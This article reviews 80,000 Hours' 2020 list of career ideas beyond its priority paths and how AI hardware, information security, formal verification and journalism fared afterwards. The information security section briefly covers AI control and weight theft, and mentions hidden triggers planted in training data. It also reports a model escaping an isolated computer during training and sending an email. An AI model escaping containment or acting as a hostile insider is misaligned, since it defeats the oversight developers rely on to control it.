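# 80,000 Hours' 2020 list of careers beyond its priority paths, and what became of them

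## What the 2020 article said and how it chose its ideas

80,000 Hours is a nonprofit that studies which careers do the most good and helps people enter them. It is named after the rough number of working hours in a career. It grew out of a lecture that Benjamin Todd and Will MacAskill gave to about twenty people in Oxford in early 2011. By Todd's count, about six of them later made big changes to their careers. By 2020 it published articles and a podcast, ran a job board and advised people one to one. It is part of effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence and reasoning to do as much good as possible. Its advice by then relied heavily on longtermism, the view that improving the long-run future is a leading moral priority.

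The "priority paths", a small set of careers that the charity recommended most strongly, were at the centre of that advice. Wiblin, Harris and Todd (2020), in *Benjamin Todd on the key ideas of 80,000 Hours*, a podcast episode recorded in November 2019, counted about ten. AI policy came first on the list, which also included technical research on AI safety, work on catastrophic biological risks, expertise on China, research into which global problems matter most, and operations management. Todd warned listeners not to read it as a ranking of the best careers for everyone. These were also the hardest careers to get into. The charity kept to paths that a fair number of people could follow, since otherwise the advice might go out of date as soon as a few readers had acted on it. A general list like this would leave out unusual individual opportunities. Todd mentioned someone who had a realistic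 chance of becoming a television magician in India, and who might well have done better to take it than to become a management consultant.

In the summer of 2020 the charity published a second, looser list, written by Arden Koehler, who was head of the web team by that November (Todd, 2021, *80,000 Hours Annual Review*). It first appeared on 26 June on the Effective Altruism Forum, the movement's main discussion site, as *Some promising career ideas beyond 80,000 Hours' priority paths* (Koehler, 2020). The charity published it on its own site on 3 August as *Ideas for high-impact careers beyond our priority paths* (Koehler, 2020).

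Both texts have been edited since they were published in the summer of 2020. The page on the 80,000 Hours site lists the ideas in a different order, with jobs at AI companies moved up from twelfth place to second, and it widens "Russia or India" to any country that may become powerful. It also links to an article first published in June 2023, on whether to work at a leading AI lab, so the charity edited the page at least once after that date, despite a notice on it that the post would not be kept current. A difference between the two versions may therefore date from August 2020 or from years later. On the forum, a reader pointed out that people could do historical research with a doctorate in economics, which would give them more career options to fall back on than one in history. Koehler promised to revise the entry, and it now includes that advice. The forum post has changed less than the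 site page, so it is still the better guide to what the charity thought in June 2020.

### Six advisers, fourteen ideas

Koehler asked six advisers which paths more people in effective altruism should explore and which career ideas were undervalued, including by 80,000 Hours. A suggestion qualified if it looked promising for the long-term future and the priority paths did not already cover it. By default, Koehler included qualifying ideas that came up twice. 80,000 Hours then spent "a little time" on each idea and wrote a few paragraphs, with links, about those that seemed most promising.

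This was a quick poll of insiders, and Koehler presented it as such. The post doesn't name the advisers or give the number who backed each idea, so readers can't tell a unanimous choice from one that only two people mentioned. At least five of the fourteen ideas were already under discussion at 80,000 Hours seven months before the list came out. In the November 2019 recording with Wiblin and colleagues, Todd talked about AI hardware, information security, non-technical jobs at AI companies, founding nonprofits, and the shortage of historians. Agreement between advisers who move in the same circles, and who may have picked up an idea from the charity itself, is weaker support for that idea than agreement between strangers would be.

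80,000 Hours still used this approach later. In a statement quoted in the forum thread *Should 80,000 Hours be more transparent about how they rank*, the charity said it regularly surveys subject experts, as well as general advisers "who share our values", and then makes judgement calls for which there is no formula.

The fourteen ideas, in the order of the June post, were:

- historian of large social trends, turning points, progress or collapse
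- specialist on Russia or India
- expert in AI hardware, the chips that train and run AI models
- information security
- public intellectual
- journalism
- policy work that matters for the long term, outside AI and biological risk
- research manager, or personal assistant to someone whose work is very valuable
- expert in formal verification, which means proving mathematically that a program or design meets a precise specification
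- using existing skills to meet a need in the effective altruism community
- founding a nonprofit
- non-technical roles in "leading AI labs", the companies that build the most capable AI models
- creating or managing a philanthropic fund meant to last a century or more
- exploring a problem area that might turn out to be pressing

Koehler gave four reasons why these careers were not already priority paths. Some, such as policy careers outside AI and biosecurity, had no full profile yet, and the charity expected to write them up later or fold them into an existing path. Others, such as information security, might be as good as the priority paths for many people, but the charity had not investigated them enough to be sure. Work such as research management would usually do less good than a priority path for someone who could succeed equally in either, though it might still be the best choice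 for a person well suited to it. Finally, some careers, such as being a public intellectual, clearly had great potential but were risky, had room for very few people, or both.

80,000 Hours left policy work and information security off the main list because it did not know enough about them, so more research could move them onto it. Research would not do the same for public intellectuals, because there isn't room for large numbers of them. In several cases, then, a career's absence from the priority paths in 2020 was not a judgment about how much good it could do. The last idea, exploring a new problem area, doesn't fit any of the four reasons very well. Koehler kept it off the main list for being "so amorphous and uncertain".

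The post also describes who should try one of these routes. In a field where few people have worked out how to do a lot of good, and where colleagues are unlikely to think about impact in the same way, a newcomer has to do that thinking alone. Koehler therefore looked for people who were self-motivated and creative, who would ask themselves often and rigorously how to steer towards the best options open to them, and who had strong personal fit with the work. This requires more initiative than a priority path, where the charity had already done some of that thinking.

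### Personal fit and comparative advantage

Personal fit is how well a person is likely to do in a career compared with others who might enter it. The EA Forum's *Personal fit* defines it as the person's productivity in the job divided by the average productivity of the other candidates likely to take it. On that definition, someone with a fit of 1 is as productive as the average of those candidates, and the value of a path for a particular person is its general value multiplied by their fit.

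This can favour a path from the second list. Suppose one career is worth 10 units of good and another is worth 6. A person whose fit is 0.4 in the first career and 1 in the second can expect 10 × 0.4 = 4 units from the first and 6 × 1 = 6 from the second. The second career is the better choice for this person as long as their fit with the first is below 0.6.

The result depends on the 10 and the 6 being fairly close. Todd told Wiblin in the podcast that working on one problem might do a hundred times as much good as working on another, and worried that people who accept this in the abstract still choose as if all problems were much alike. If the first career were worth 100 instead of 10, a fit of 0.4 would still yield 40. Fit is a good guide among options of similar value. Koehler thought information security might be similar in value to the priority paths, but did not say so of everything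 on the list.

Koehler's article argues from fit and never mentions comparative advantage, which people often confuse with fit. A person's comparative advantage is the role in which they add most to the total good a group does, given what the others could do instead. In a second invented example, Ana and Ben belong to a small group that needs one researcher and one communicator. The table shows how much good each would do in either role.

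| | Research | Communication |
|---|---|---|
| Ana | 10 | 8 |
| Ben | 6 | 2 |

Ana is better than Ben at both research and communication, and she does more good in research. But if she takes the research post, Ben has to do the communication, and together they produce 10 + 2 = 12 units. If they swap, they produce 8 + 6 = 14, because Ana loses 2 units by leaving research and Ben gains 4 by entering it. So Ana should do the communication, even though she is the better researcher.

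The example depends on each role having only one vacancy. With two research posts, both people should do research, for a total of 16, and comparative advantage no longer matters. Todd made the same point with a different pair of people in August 2018, in 80,000 Hours' *Should you play to your comparative advantage when choosing your career?*, and added a second condition, that the others must respond to what one does. If Ben will take the communication post whatever Ana does, Ana should stay in research. Todd had faced a real case of this kind in the charity's early days, when Todd and a colleague called Matt were both choosing between running it and earning money to fund it. They judged that Todd would run it better and that Matt could earn more, so Todd ran it and Matt earned, even though Todd, considered alone, might have done more good by earning.

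Such tidy cases are rare. Working out your comparative advantage requires knowing how well everyone else would do in every job they might take, so 80,000 Hours advised readers to start with what would be best ignoring coordination, then adjust if they could learn more. *Comparative advantage does not mean doing the thing you're best at*, a later forum post, is more critical of the theory, which in its author's experience misleads people more often than it helps them. That seems about right for someone choosing a job alone, but less clearly so for a charity that advises thousands of people. Koehler asked the advisers where more people from effective altruism ought to go, which was already partly a question about gaps in a group, and those can't be identified from an individual's fit alone.

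### Why people crowded into a few organisations

Three days after Koehler's post, Robert Wiblin, who hosted the charity's podcast, published a companion piece, *Consider a wider range of jobs, paths and problems* (Wiblin, 2020). He complained that many people who wanted to improve the long-term future had fixed on a handful of organisations that were openly effective altruist, longtermist or concerned with AI. He wrote that these organisations could not take in thousands of people any time soon, and that they were the wrong place for most people to start, even those who hoped to end up there.

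Wiblin guessed at several causes. These organisations publish and promote what they do, so people notice them. People enjoy working with colleagues they already know or who see the world the same way. They also avoid having to pioneer their own path, which can be intimidating and is often difficult. The jobs feel safe and legitimate because others can tell at once that the work is worthwhile. And 80,000 Hours, among others, had talked about them more. Wiblin feared that the result was too little independent thinking. He also feared that people were applying repeatedly for a few posts that might not suit them, and building less career capital (the skills, contacts, credentials and savings that make later work more effective) in the meantime.

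To show that people had other options, the post reprinted thirteen of Koehler's fourteen ideas, omitting the exploration of new problem areas, and counted the openings on the charity's job board. There were 131 in AI, 95 in international coordination, 66 in biosecurity and 82 in other fields, many of them at employers unconnected to effective altruism. Wiblin also suggested that people should show more respect to those who work out an unusual path for themselves. But the post conceded that anyone who could get a job at DeepMind, Google's AI company, or at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy should probably take it.

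A reader, Adam Scholl, responded that perhaps people focused on a few organisations because they expected those to produce the vast majority of the impact. He asked whether Wiblin thought impact was spread more evenly than that, or only that applicants should be. Gavin Taylor replied that impact might well be concentrated, but that people had so far found only some of the organisations where it was concentrated, and others might not exist yet. Taylor added that if applicants spread out, the known organisations could still fill their posts, and some of the remaining applicants might discover or start other high-impact organisations.

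Taylor's answer holds up, and another argument supports it. Even if ten organisations did nearly all the good, they would still hire someone for each vacancy, so the successful applicant's counterfactual impact would be only the extra good they did compared with what the runner-up would have done. That difference may be large for an exceptional candidate, but it is probably small for most applicants, and those who are never hired have no impact through the job.

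Luis Mota had a more practical objection. Mota already knew that the top paths were competitive and had planned for failing to get into one, but didn't know enough about the alternatives. Mota wrote that more lists of problems and organisations would not fix this. Readers needed guidance on how to explore an unfamiliar area, find employers in it, and respond to rejection by their first-choice organisation, along with accounts of people who had managed it. After several years of work on a career plan, Mota had found it much easier to learn from effective altruist writing why to take a path than how to take it.

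Koehler's list could do little about this. On AI hardware, for instance, Koehler reported finding no research that laid out specific strategies, and told readers to think creatively. Such gaps were hard to avoid, since several ideas were on the list precisely because nobody at the charity had studied them. Readers considering those ideas got the least guidance, though they needed it most. In the post, Koehler did ask readers which routes within each career they thought were best and worst.

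### Three ways to judge a route

How well any of the fourteen ideas fared can depend on whether one judges by what 80,000 Hours later recommended, how demand for the work changed, or what the people who took the route achieved.

Whether 80,000 Hours now recommends a career is the easiest thing to check. By mid-2026 its website menu listed AI hardware, AI security, journalism and founding new organisations among its top career paths. These promotions show that the charity changed its mind, perhaps for good reasons, but they are weak evidence that the 2020 list was right, because the charity is judging its own list.

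Demand, meaning how many employers and funders want people to do the work, can even make the ranking misleading, because a path can drop when its vacancies are filled. In 2018 the charity published a good deal about the need for operations managers. Readers took such jobs, and organisations also found it easier than expected to hire from outside the movement. A year later there were fewer vacancies and the charity ranked the path a little lower, which Todd described to Wiblin and colleagues as a big success.

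Evidence of what people achieved is the hardest to find. Booming demand for security staff, for example, does not show that a reader of the 2020 article did anything that another recruit would not have done. 80,000 Hours did try to count the people it had influenced. For 2020, Todd reported 11 net new "top plan changes" and 188 "criteria-based" ones, the charity's terms for career changes it had helped bring about and checked against its own standards. The published summary does not break these down by career path, and a changed plan does not show what the person went on to achieve. No study has followed the people who took up the fourteen ideas.

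## AI hardware, information security and formal verification

Three of the fourteen ideas called for a technical specialism, and 80,000 Hours had investigated none of them in any depth. By late 2026 it recommended AI hardware and information security to people who suit them, but was still undecided about formal verification.

### AI hardware

*Some promising career ideas beyond 80,000 Hours' priority paths* argued that if AI is an especially important technology and chips are an important input to it, people who understand chips will find ways to be useful, even if nobody can yet say exactly how. Koehler gave four examples. Hardware experts could forecast AI progress, because compute (the processing power used to train and run AI models) is a measurable input. They could advise governments on rules for making, importing and exporting specialised chips. They could help AI projects prove how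 much compute they use, which matters if two rivals promise each other not to train models above a certain size. They could also help safety-minded labs meet their hardware needs.

With no ready-made strategy to follow, readers had to devise their own. One of them was a graduate student, posting as Toph, who worked near the field of quantum computing hardware. Toph spent about 100 hours on the question and published the results in January 2021 as *What does it mean to become an expert in AI Hardware?*

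Toph's first impression was that one more expert would add little to forecasting. Ajeya Cotra, at Open Philanthropy, had already written a detailed forecast of AI timelines that included the future price of compute. But people who had built chips might notice things that others missed. Danny Hernandez, who worked on forecasting at OpenAI, had told the 80,000 Hours podcast that such people were best placed to forecast hardware trends, and that there weren't many of them.

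Toph was cautiously optimistic about policy. Software is decentralised and hard to regulate, but only a few companies make the equipment that produces the most advanced chips, so governments that control the equipment gain some control over who develops AI. Hernandez thought someone with a hardware background who added a master's in public policy could quickly become one of the best-credentialed people in the area.

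Toph found a paper with concrete proposals for proving compute use, including more secure AI chips and very detailed measurement of a single project's compute, but did not know whether mainstream hardware security research would produce them. The fourth use was vaguer, and Toph guessed that it meant working in industry and answering questions from effective altruist organisations. Toph also noted that better AI chips might simply bring powerful AI sooner. Koehler replied that the fourth use could also mean making sure companies that put safety first could get the hardware they needed.

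When an electrical engineering student asked in the comments which path to choose, Toph leaned towards hardware security because it related to many of the other paths and seemed less likely to speed up AI without making it safer.

Toph's plans included an online course in photonics (chips that compute with light), a hardware internship in the summer of 2021, and an application for a science policy fellowship. Plan A was to spend perhaps five years in industry and then manage research programmes at a US government agency. Plan B was to stay in policy, and the fallback was a job in quantum computing.

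A researcher who worked on hardware forecasts at the Future of Humanity Institute and AI Impacts, two research groups, disagreed that the movement already had enough expertise. Cotra's forecast relied on the sale price of chips, which leaves out electricity, data centres and networking, and overstates the cost to a company such as Google that produces its own. The researcher also thought that effective altruists misused Moore's law, which concerns the number of transistors on a chip, not how much computing a dollar buys. One paper had estimated that performance per dollar on general-purpose processors grew by only 8% a year between 2008 and 2013, whereas doubling every two years would have meant about 41% a year. It was hard to get time with experts who could help with such questions, and most of those the researcher reached had deep knowledge of a very narrow area.

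This reply is better evidence of a shortage than Koehler's general argument because it came from someone who needed the experts and couldn't find enough of them, though it is only one person's experience.

Toph removed some outdated material from the post in June 2023, but did not say whether any of the plans had worked out. The investigation did help other people. The Centre for Effective Altruism awarded it fourth place and $300 in the forum's prize for January 2021. Jessica Wen, who co-founded the now-closed organisation High Impact Engineers, later recommended it to someone interested in computer hardware. She also mentioned Lennart Heim, a former computer engineer who had gone to work at the think tank RAND. Heim's career shows that the route exists, but not that the 2020 list influenced him.

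### From chips to compute governance

The missing strategy began to appear soon afterwards. In autumn 2021 *Transformative AI and Compute*, a four-part series on the forum, argued that compute is easier to quantify than data or algorithms, which makes it easier to analyse and govern. In October 2022 the United States restricted exports to China of advanced AI chips and the equipment for making them. Heim explained in *Lennart Heim on the compute governance era*, an 80,000 Hours interview from June 2023, that the controls were aimed at chips for training AI in data centres, not the chips in tanks and rockets, which are closer to the one in a washing machine. Koehler's post had suggested advising on chip policy, and within two and a half years there was a practical need for it.

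80,000 Hours then commissioned a career review, *AI hardware*, from Erich Grunewald. He wrote it as a contractor while working on compute governance at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), according to IAPS's *How Expertise in AI hardware Can Help with AI Governance*. The review recommended the path after a "medium-depth" investigation. Grunewald worked in the field, which probably made the review better informed but also more likely to be favourable.

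Grunewald estimated that in mid-2023 the equivalent of 3 to 12 full-time workers were forecasting AI progress with a focus on hardware and on existential risk, meaning threats to humanity's survival or long-term potential. The equivalent of another 10 to 20 worked on other compute governance projects. Grunewald based these figures on asking around and counting known people, and excluded support staff. Researchers told Grunewald that they badly needed hardware experts, but it was less clear whether they needed many more or just a few, or whether they would still need them five years later.

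The review was most enthusiastic about people who already had hardware expertise, because gaining useful expertise takes some years of study or work. Grunewald was unsure that hardware was the best thing for someone with no background to learn. The review also described more ways to do harm than Koehler had mentioned. Restricting chips might increase international tension or concentrate power, and bad actors might exploit a system built to monitor compute. High industry salaries could also keep people in jobs that did little good.

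The field kept growing. In 2024, Sastry, Heim, Belfield and many co-authors, with contacts at OpenAI, the Centre for the Governance of AI and Cambridge, published *Computing Power and the Governance of AI*, which ends by suggesting guardrails against the risks of compute governance itself. A 2024 comment on *An Analysis of Engineering Jobs on the 80,000 Hours Job Board* said that the charity intended to list more semiconductor and chip jobs.

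### Does hardware still predict AI progress?

When Koehler wrote, compute looked like the main driver of AI progress. In *Danny Hernandez on forecasting and the drivers of AI progress*, Hernandez reported that the best AI systems used about 300,000 times more training compute than in 2012, while better algorithms had made systems 25 times more efficient at the same tasks. Multiplying the two gives a combined gain of 7.5 million times, and compute accounts for about four-fifths of that on a logarithmic scale. The comparison is rough, because being more efficient at an old task is not the same as being able to do a new one.

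On 4 December 2026 Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that algorithmic progress had come to dominate the growth in model capabilities in recent years. He said Anthropic had trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, with fewer than 10^26 operations, and that public estimates of their training compute had typically been too high.

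This is a serious problem for Koehler's version of the forecasting argument. If Kaplan is right, someone who had predicted the price and supply of chips perfectly would still have missed the main source of recent gains. Compute has also been harder for outsiders to measure than Koehler's argument assumed. But Kaplan called compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, which is consistent with his other statement because researchers find better algorithms by running experiments, and the experiments need chips. Hardware forecasters can still be useful if they consider how much compute a company has for research as well as the size of its largest training run. They would also need to understand algorithms, so hardware expertise alone is less useful for forecasting than it seemed in 2020.

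Compute governance has a similar difficulty. A rule that covered only training runs above 10^26 operations would have missed most of those Claude models. Heim had already raised the challenge of more efficient algorithms, which let developers reach the same capability with fewer chips, in a 2023 interview.

### Verifying how people use chips

The idea of proving compute use has held up better. If the United States and China agreed to limit AI development, each would want evidence that the other was complying, but neither would give the other's engineers open access to its data centres. 80,000 Hours' 2026 career review *AI security* describes several technical approaches. Chips could carry hardware "fingerprints", and their packaging could detect and report tampering or unauthorised movement. A chip could also use a cryptographic signature to prove its identity and location to a registry,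 with the credentials stored in a protected area of the chip so that nobody could extract or forge them. Verification also has to cover what a training run involves, and the methods have to withstand a national government's attempts to evade them.

Some of this has reached the prototype stage. *Gabriel Kulp*, a profile of a RAND fellow on the website of the AI safety training programme MATS, describes new hands-on work building and testing secure computing infrastructure, and earlier work on export control through chip features and on verifying AI agreements. The review lists verification and hardware among the areas with the worst shortages of people. Toph's 2021 guess, made with little knowledge of security, has therefore held up well so far. But the evidence is limited to prototypes and vacancies, and a working system that two rival governments trust would be a much larger achievement.

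### Information security

The 2020 entry on information security relied on a forecast by researchers at Open Philanthropy. They argued that as machine learning and bioengineering became more powerful, these technologies would need better protection from misuse, theft and tampering. The researchers had found few security experts focused on catastrophic risks, and predicted high demand for them over the next ten years.

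Koehler also reported that Bruce Schneier, a prominent security expert, had agreed on the charity's podcast that security would become increasingly crucial, but doubted that AI and biological risks were special cases. If he is right, and a power grid or a voting system needs protection just as badly, someone with security skills has no particular reason to choose an AI company.

More than six years later, the forecast of demand looks right. 80,000 Hours now recommends AI security based on an "in-depth investigation", and reports that the field is short of people across the board. *What 3 654 job postings tell us about talent needs in AI*, which analysed three years of AI safety vacancies from the charity's job board, found that information security seemed to be a very important skill at AI labs. The charity chooses which vacancies to list, so this is weaker evidence about the job market in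 general. The 2026 review does not give the number of people in the field, which Grunewald had given for hardware, so it is hard to tell how fast the field has grown.

The evidence on Schneier's doubt is mixed. The review concedes that AI security still resembles conventional security work in its methods and mindset. Early researchers on "AI control", which means limiting the damage an AI system could do if it pursued goals its users did not intend, even missed useful ideas from sandboxing, an established technique for isolating software. The Mythos model, which Anthropic held back in April 2026, increased the need for security almost everywhere. Anthropic reported that the model could find flaws in "every major operating system and web browser", and worked with a few partners to scan critical infrastructure and repair the bugs.

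AI companies still have assets that few other employers have, and face threats that few others face. Their model weights are the learned numbers that make up a trained model, so a thief who copies them has the model and can strip out its safeguards. An attacker can plant hidden triggers in training data. The AI system may itself act like a hostile insider, one that can access more internal systems than any one employee and act faster than people can intervene. According to the review, Mythos escaped from an isolated computer during training, got online and sent an email. Schneier was probably right that these problems call for mostly ordinary security skills, but the review argues that those skills do most good when applied to worst-case AI scenarios, because much less effort goes into those than into everyday attacks.

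The 2020 and 2026 advice differs most on who should enter the field. In 2020 the charity told newcomers to study computer science and statistics, learn the details of the systems they wanted to protect, and take part in "capture the flag" hacking competitions. In its 2026 review, it says the work is a much better fit for people who already have security experience, because they can teach themselves the necessary AI concepts, whereas learning to think like an attacker takes time and practice. It advises them to start applying for jobs straight away. Newcomers have a harder route, but they can still try to become expert quickly in one narrow subfield or join a research fellowship.

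A beginner who followed the 2020 advice could by now be one of the experienced people the field wants, but nobody has counted how many did. Good pay also makes it harder to tell how much each recruit adds, because it might have attracted someone competent anyway. Frontier AI companies pay a lot, and even nonprofits can match the salaries of other security jobs. The case that a recruit makes a difference is strongest for people willing to work on neglected problems, such as verifying treaties or controlling misaligned AI, when an ordinary security job would pay them just as well.

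### Formal verification and Rohin Shah's objection

Formal verification drew the sharpest disagreement of the three. Koehler's original entry suggested that proof assistants, programs that check every step of a proof, might help people create AI systems that provably have the properties "required for the AI system to reliably do what we want it to do". It suggested they might also help generate programs for some part of the alignment problem, which is how to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend.

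Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, replied on the forum that this path probably wouldn't have much impact. In the argument, proving an AI system safe takes two steps. The first is to prove that the design has the desired properties, and the second is to prove that the code matches the design. If both proofs succeed, the code has those properties too.

Shah argued that people usually do the first part with ordinary mathematics, which is more abstract and takes several orders of magnitude less effort than proving everything about the system directly in a proof assistant. Formal verification helps with the second part by catching bugs. But Shah struggled to think of a bug that would turn a safely designed system into a powerful adversary of humanity. Even if someone accidentally reversed the sign on the system's reward, so that it sought what it should avoid, the developers would probably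 notice long before it became dangerous. A bug might still cause a disaster, for example by turning an instruction to call Russia into one to launch nuclear missiles, but Shah thought this unlikely and not specific to AI alignment.

Koehler suggested that bugs might matter more than this, and that a proof assistant might sometimes prove things that people could not. Shah answered that, with rare exceptions, the automation in proof assistants filled in details that a mathematician wouldn't bother to write down. Another commenter recalled attending a conference on the subject where the practical applications were all about catching bugs, for instance in air traffic control software. Such work was useful for safety, but seemed easy to delegate to people with no interest in effective altruism.

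The best reply came much later, from someone who had spent a good part of an undergraduate degree on formal verification research. The commenter argued that mathematicians make mistakes in a non-trivial fraction of their proofs, so with stakes this high it could be worth formally checking the proof about the design too. Proof assistants were immature, the commenter added, and might improve a great deal. The commenter was also unsure that design and code would separate cleanly in the AI systems people build. This last doubt seems important, since developers train a modern model's behaviour into it rather than writing it out as a design for programmers to follow. That also makes the original proposal harder, because there may be no clear design to prove anything about.

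One participant sketched a more ambitious use, in which people would prove that a simple first generation of AI systems was aligned, and each generation would then prove that the next one was too. In February 2022 the same person added that they did not see formal verification as a promising career path.

80,000 Hours appears to have accepted the criticism. Its site no longer suggests proving that a whole AI system will reliably do what people want. It says only that proof assistants might eventually generate programs for "some sub-parts" of the alignment problem, and that someone would first have to specify those parts correctly in formal terms.

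### What the Riemann proof changed

Shah's point about weak automation no longer holds. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. He had found the proof with the company's AI model Claude, as Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (November 2026). It was 17 million lines long and written in Lean, a proof assistant. The next day, after several independent checks, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026). With a mathematician's guidance, an AI model can now produce formal proofs millions of lines long, and the proof assistant checks them. 80,000 Hours' *Expert on formal verification* still described proof assistants as "not well-developed"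 in October 2026, but that description is now out of date.

Making proofs easier to produce makes it more practical to verify both designs and code. It may also make people whose main skill is writing proofs by hand less valuable, and that skill is a large part of what someone who took up the field in 2020 would have learned.

Formal verification requires a precise statement of what to prove. The Riemann hypothesis has had one since the nineteenth century, but there is no agreed formal statement of what it means for a general-purpose AI system to be safe. Even simple specifications can go wrong. If a programmer specifies only that a sorting program's output must be in ascending order, a program that always returns an empty list meets the specification. Requiring the output to contain the same items as the input completes the specification for sorting, but it is hard to know when the list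 of requirements is complete for an AI system that acts in the world.

*High Impact Careers in Formal Verification*, a longer forum assessment from 2021, reached a pessimistic conclusion partly for this reason. Its author put the probability that AI existential safety is not a route to impact for an expert in verification tools at between two-thirds and three-quarters. A specialist in software testing replied that writing safety properties in code is valuable even without proofs, because it forces people to be clear about what they want and lets a computer search for cases that violate those properties. This benefit is more modest than a guarantee of safety, but it depends less on having a complete specification.

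Verification work aimed at AI safety now exists on a small scale. Max Tegmark, a physicist at MIT, and collaborators have sought experienced researchers to develop methods for AI systems to write code and prove that it meets a specification. Their broader aim is "guaranteed safe AI", in which developers would rely on a system's output only if it came with a proof that it satisfies a safety specification, given a model of the world. This approach benefits when proofs are easy to produce, but someone must get both the specification and the model of the world right.

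Formal verification skills can also be applied to security, which is a less demanding use of them. The 2026 AI security review says that formal verification experts can do a lot of good in research by setting high standards for security, and it recommends a conference on formal methods and AI. In 2020, Shah said that verification might be worthwhile for cybersecurity, but that people with that aim should simply become cybersecurity experts.

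80,000 Hours still labels formal verification "Sometimes recommended — under-researched". An earlier copy of its page, *Formal verification expert*, describes the "shallow investigation" behind this label as interviews with several people and at least half a day of reading, or similar. The page links to Shah's objection but does not reflect the change in what proof assistants can do.

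## Public writing and journalism

Koehler listed public intellectuals and journalists separately in 2020, but made much the same case for both. Someone who popularises an important idea can have a very large effect, because so many people may hear it. Koehler thought it especially valuable to make people aware of global catastrophic risks, of how present actions affect the long-term future, and of effective altruism. Journalists could also give a platform to people the public might not otherwise hear from.

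Koehler expected either career to fit only a small number of people because competition is fierce, particularly for the long articles, books, podcasts and documentaries that suit complicated ideas. Koehler also warned that communicators can do harm by promoting a mistaken idea or by putting people off a good one. *Journalism*, a later 80,000 Hours career review, gives a possible example of putting people off. Some years ago, people who wanted freer immigration defended open borders in the press. Opponents now use "open borders" as an insult, so the advocates may have created more backlash than support, though nobody can say so with confidence.

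### Is academia the best place to start?

Koehler suggested that would-be public intellectuals start in academia. Academics have to become experts in something, they get a lot of practice at writing, and their profession's high standards make other people more willing to believe them. They can try out a blog or podcast on the side. But Koehler thought becoming a successful public intellectual was probably harder than becoming a successful academic, since it often requires some academic success, plus excellent communication skills and a lot of time spent building a public profile.

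80,000 Hours has barely changed this reasoning since 2020. Between December 2025 and August 2026, it renamed its page on the subject from *Public intellectual* to *Public communication* but left the text the same. Compared with the 2020 entry, the page adds a sentence on how ideas can affect policy, culture and technology, and includes podcasters and YouTubers among its examples of people who succeed outside academia. It still advises starting in academia and still carries the label "shallow investigation".

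On that page, 80,000 Hours recommends podcast interviews with Ezra Klein, Zvi Mowshowitz, Dean Ball, Vitalik Buterin and Julia Galef, none of whom became known through university research. Klein started as a blogger, co-founded the news site Vox and became a *New York Times* columnist. Mowshowitz played the card game Magic: The Gathering professionally and worked as a trader before writing a widely read newsletter on AI. Ball wrote about AI policy for think tanks and in a newsletter, then advised the White House in 2025. Buterin dropped out of university and co-founded Ethereum, a cryptocurrency network. Galef is known for a podcast and a book about clear thinking.

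Several academics have shaped the debate on AI too. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks at the University of Toronto, left Google in 2023 to speak freely about the dangers of AI, and newspapers around the world covered his departure. Yoshua Bengio, in Montreal, led an international scientific report on AI safety. Nick Bostrom, then a philosopher at Oxford, wrote *Superintelligence*. The linguist Emily Bender helped popularise the sceptical description of language models as "stochastic parrots".

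Their careers support Koehler's point about credibility, but Hinton and Bengio had decades of research behind them when they began warning the public. A student who started a doctorate in 2020 in order to speak about AI might only have finished it around 2025. Mowshowitz and Ball found influential readers for their AI writing within a few years. For someone who mainly wants to explain or comment on AI, academia now looks like a slow route into that work, though it is still a good one for people who also want to do the research.

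A list of famous names leaves out everyone who tried and failed. *Communicating ideas*, 80,000 Hours' guide to the skills involved, notes that fewer than 1% of YouTube channels have more than 100,000 subscribers. It also gives "extremely rough" signs of promise after two to four years, such as a newsletter with over 5,000 subscribers or a podcast with about 3,000 downloads an episode. These numbers are modest, and a small audience can be enough if it is the right one. Viktor Zhdanov, who lobbied the World Health Organization to begin eradicating smallpox, had to convince the members of its assembly, where the proposal passed by two votes.

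### How a news story has an effect

80,000 Hours examined journalism more closely, in a "medium-depth" investigation by someone who had worked in the industry. News stories can build pressure for a new policy. Reporters at Vox, Kaiser Health News and NPR spent years collecting outrageous surprise medical bills sent to American patients, and the resulting public anger appears to have led to a law restricting such bills. Reporting can also expose wrongdoing. Scott Pruitt resigned as head of the US Environmental Protection Agency after stories about his personal use of public funds, and complained of "unrelenting attacks" in his resignation letter. But his successor had similar politics, so the resignation may have changed little about how the agency regulated pollution.

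Kelsey Piper, who wrote for Vox's Future Perfect section, told 80,000 Hours in 2019 that a median article got 15,000 to 20,000 readers. An article with 100,000 readers was a great success. Some had only 2,000, but these could still be worthwhile if the right person read them. Piper published about four pieces a week.

News outlets depend on advertising and subscriptions, so they reward stories that hold readers' attention. For example, they compete to name a presidential candidate's running mate a day before the official announcement, which does readers almost no good. Editors often choose a junior reporter's subjects and write the headline, which more people see than the article. Reporters who care about impact can't ignore these pressures, because a story that nobody reads rarely changes anything. Prestigious outlets also make serious mistakes. In 2002 the *New York Times* published a story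 about Iraq's supposed attempts to buy parts for a nuclear weapon. The story relied heavily on anonymous officials, and the Bush administration later cited it to argue for war.

It is hard to prove that a story caused anything. 80,000 Hours looked for systematic studies of the impact of journalism and found little beyond a white paper on the nonprofit outlet ProPublica. Some of its best evidence concerns an opinion piece by Zeynep Tufekci, who argued for wearing masks against COVID-19 in March 2020, when health authorities were advising against it. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention changed its advice in April, and a senior scientist there who had been pushing for the change called Tufekci's criticism the "tipping point". Such direct testimony is rare, and even here the agency might have changed its advice a few weeks later without her.

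Tufekci is a sociologist, and Elizabeth Warren was a law professor when she wrote another of the review's examples, a 2007 article proposing a federal agency to regulate financial products. Both cases support Koehler's advice about academia better than the charity's list of podcasts does.

### OpenAI's exit agreements

In May 2024 Piper reported in Vox that OpenAI had asked departing employees to promise never to criticise the company. Those who refused risked losing equity they had already earned, which could be worth millions of dollars. Sam Altman, the chief executive, responded publicly that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity, that the clause about losing equity should not have been in its documents, and that he had not known about it. Piper then published details of company documents that contained such terms, including some documents Altman had signed. Within days, OpenAI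 told former employees that it would not enforce the terms, and released them from the promise not to criticise it unless the promise was mutual.

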